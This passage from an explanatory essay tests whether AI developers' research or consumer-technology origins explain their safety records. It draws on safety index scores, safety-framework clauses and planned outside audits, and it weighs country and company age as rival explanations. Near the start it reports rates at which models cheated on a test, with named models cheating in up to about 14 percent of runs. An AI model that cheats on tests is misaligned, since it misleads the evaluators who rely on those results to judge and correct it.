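| Gemini 4 Neon | Research 4%, consumer 51% | Research 6%, consumer 26% |
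| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Research 23%, consumer 51% | Research 33%, consumer 26% |

In the bottom-right cell, companies with research origins cheat more than the others. The companies are the same in all four cells.

The two Google models are 54.8 points apart. When Neon represents Google, the widest gap between the four companies is smaller, at 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google's origin can't explain a difference between two of its own models, but differences in size or training might. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent.

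Gray Swan has run the cheating test on 20 models, but these don't provide a better sample of origins than four companies do, because models from the same company share an origin. Testing more Gemini models, for example, gives a more accurate cheating rate for Google but adds no new company to compare.

### Country and age

The Future of Life Institute's overall scores cover more companies. Of the six developers in the table of scores, three began in research, Meta and xAI in consumer technology, and DeepSeek in trading. Origin explains 89 percent of the variation between the six, by the same calculation used for the battery firms' inspection scores. Only three of the 60 ways to sort six companies into groups of three, two and one explain as much. But moving OpenAI from research to consumer technology cuts the figure to 61 percent.

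The Institute also graded three other companies. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing and scored 0.88. Alibaba Cloud belongs to an online retailer and scored 0.87. Mistral, a French company whose founders had been researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, came last with 0.33. With these companies included, origin explains 28 percent of the variation in scores.

Any way of sorting the companies will explain something by luck. On average, a random sorting explains

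(number of groups − 1) / (number of companies − 1)

of the variation, which is 2/8, or 25 percent, for nine companies in three groups. Origin does barely better than that.

| How the nine companies are sorted | Variation explained | Average for a random sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, with OpenAI as research | 28% | 25% |
| Origin, with OpenAI as consumer technology | 14% | 25% |
| Country (United States, China or France, by owner) | 53% | 25% |
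| Age (started in 2023 or earlier than that) | 49% | 13% |

Regulation seems to have mattered more than origins for the three Chinese companies, which came from a university, a retailer and a hedge fund but all scored between 0.47 and 0.88. The Future of Life Institute thought their ratings largely reflected China's regulations, since none of them had published a full safety framework.

Age also fits well. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023. A young company has had less time to hire safety staff and write policies, and may be in more of a hurry to catch up. But anyone who chooses 2023 as the dividing line after seeing the grades is fitting the line to the results, as Boeing's critics do when they choose the merger, so the 49 percent figure overstates how well age explains the grades.

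Nine companies are too few to separate these causes. DeepSeek is Chinese, young and the only one that came from trading, so its low score could be evidence for any of the three explanations. Size and wealth are two more possible explanations. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all rich or have rich owners, and their scores range from 2.01 to 0.87.

The problem is worse with six companies. A formula with a starting value and five factors, such as origin, country, age, size and wealth, can normally reproduce any six scores exactly, even random ones. Too few companies match in everything but origin to isolate its effect. Researchers would need, for example, several American developers that started in 2023 with similar funding, some founded by traders and some by professors.

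### Auditors by 31 December

Companies with different origins have weakened their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarizes the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

Some safety frameworks let companies take competitors' behavior into account. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it consider how much risk its models add beyond what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, rules like these make it easier for others to follow. DiMaggio and Powell's theory of isomorphism predicts that companies will grow alike, and they can do so by becoming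 less careful.

A voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 may now push them the other way. Six companies have agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further by creating a regulator that could block dangerous models.

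The six developers start from different places on auditing. In the 2025 framework assessment, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI scored 0 percent for internal audit, while Anthropic scored 25. Anthropic also scored 75 percent for outside audits, against 10 percent for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but it limited its auditors to checking whether it had followed its own procedures. By January all six could have an auditor, and a new assessment of their documents would probably find them much more alike, though hiring an auditor is easy to copy. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have no common standard to apply.

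If the audits change conduct, their findings should sometimes delay a release or force a company to spend money. The nuclear industry's INPO, for example, got a utility to replace its chief executive. By contrast, Knight Capital reviewed and approved its own controls before its $460 million loss. Outsiders should worry more about an auditor who finds nothing serious in a year of rapid releases than about one who finds many serious problems.

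Letting an auditor publish an unedited report would be another sign. All 12 frameworks in the 2025 assessment scored 0 percent on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The number of reported faults might well rise at first, as staff find that reporting them leads to repairs.

Researchers should also compare the six with companies outside the accord. For example, the six might take an average of 60 days to repair a serious fault before the audits and 40 days a year later. If the other companies go from 80 days to 60 over the same year, both groups improved by 20 days, so the audits probably added nothing. If the others stay at 80, the audits are a plausible cause of the six's faster repairs, though the six may also have been the companies most willing to improve.

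The audits could provide a fairer test of origin too, because all six companies will face similar requirements. Before the first reports appear, a researcher could write down what each company's origin predicts, for example that Meta and xAI will release early and repair quickly, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind will publish their methods but leave more of the safety work to individual teams. The researcher could then check the predictions against faults the common standards don't cover, where the companies have to rely on their own habits.
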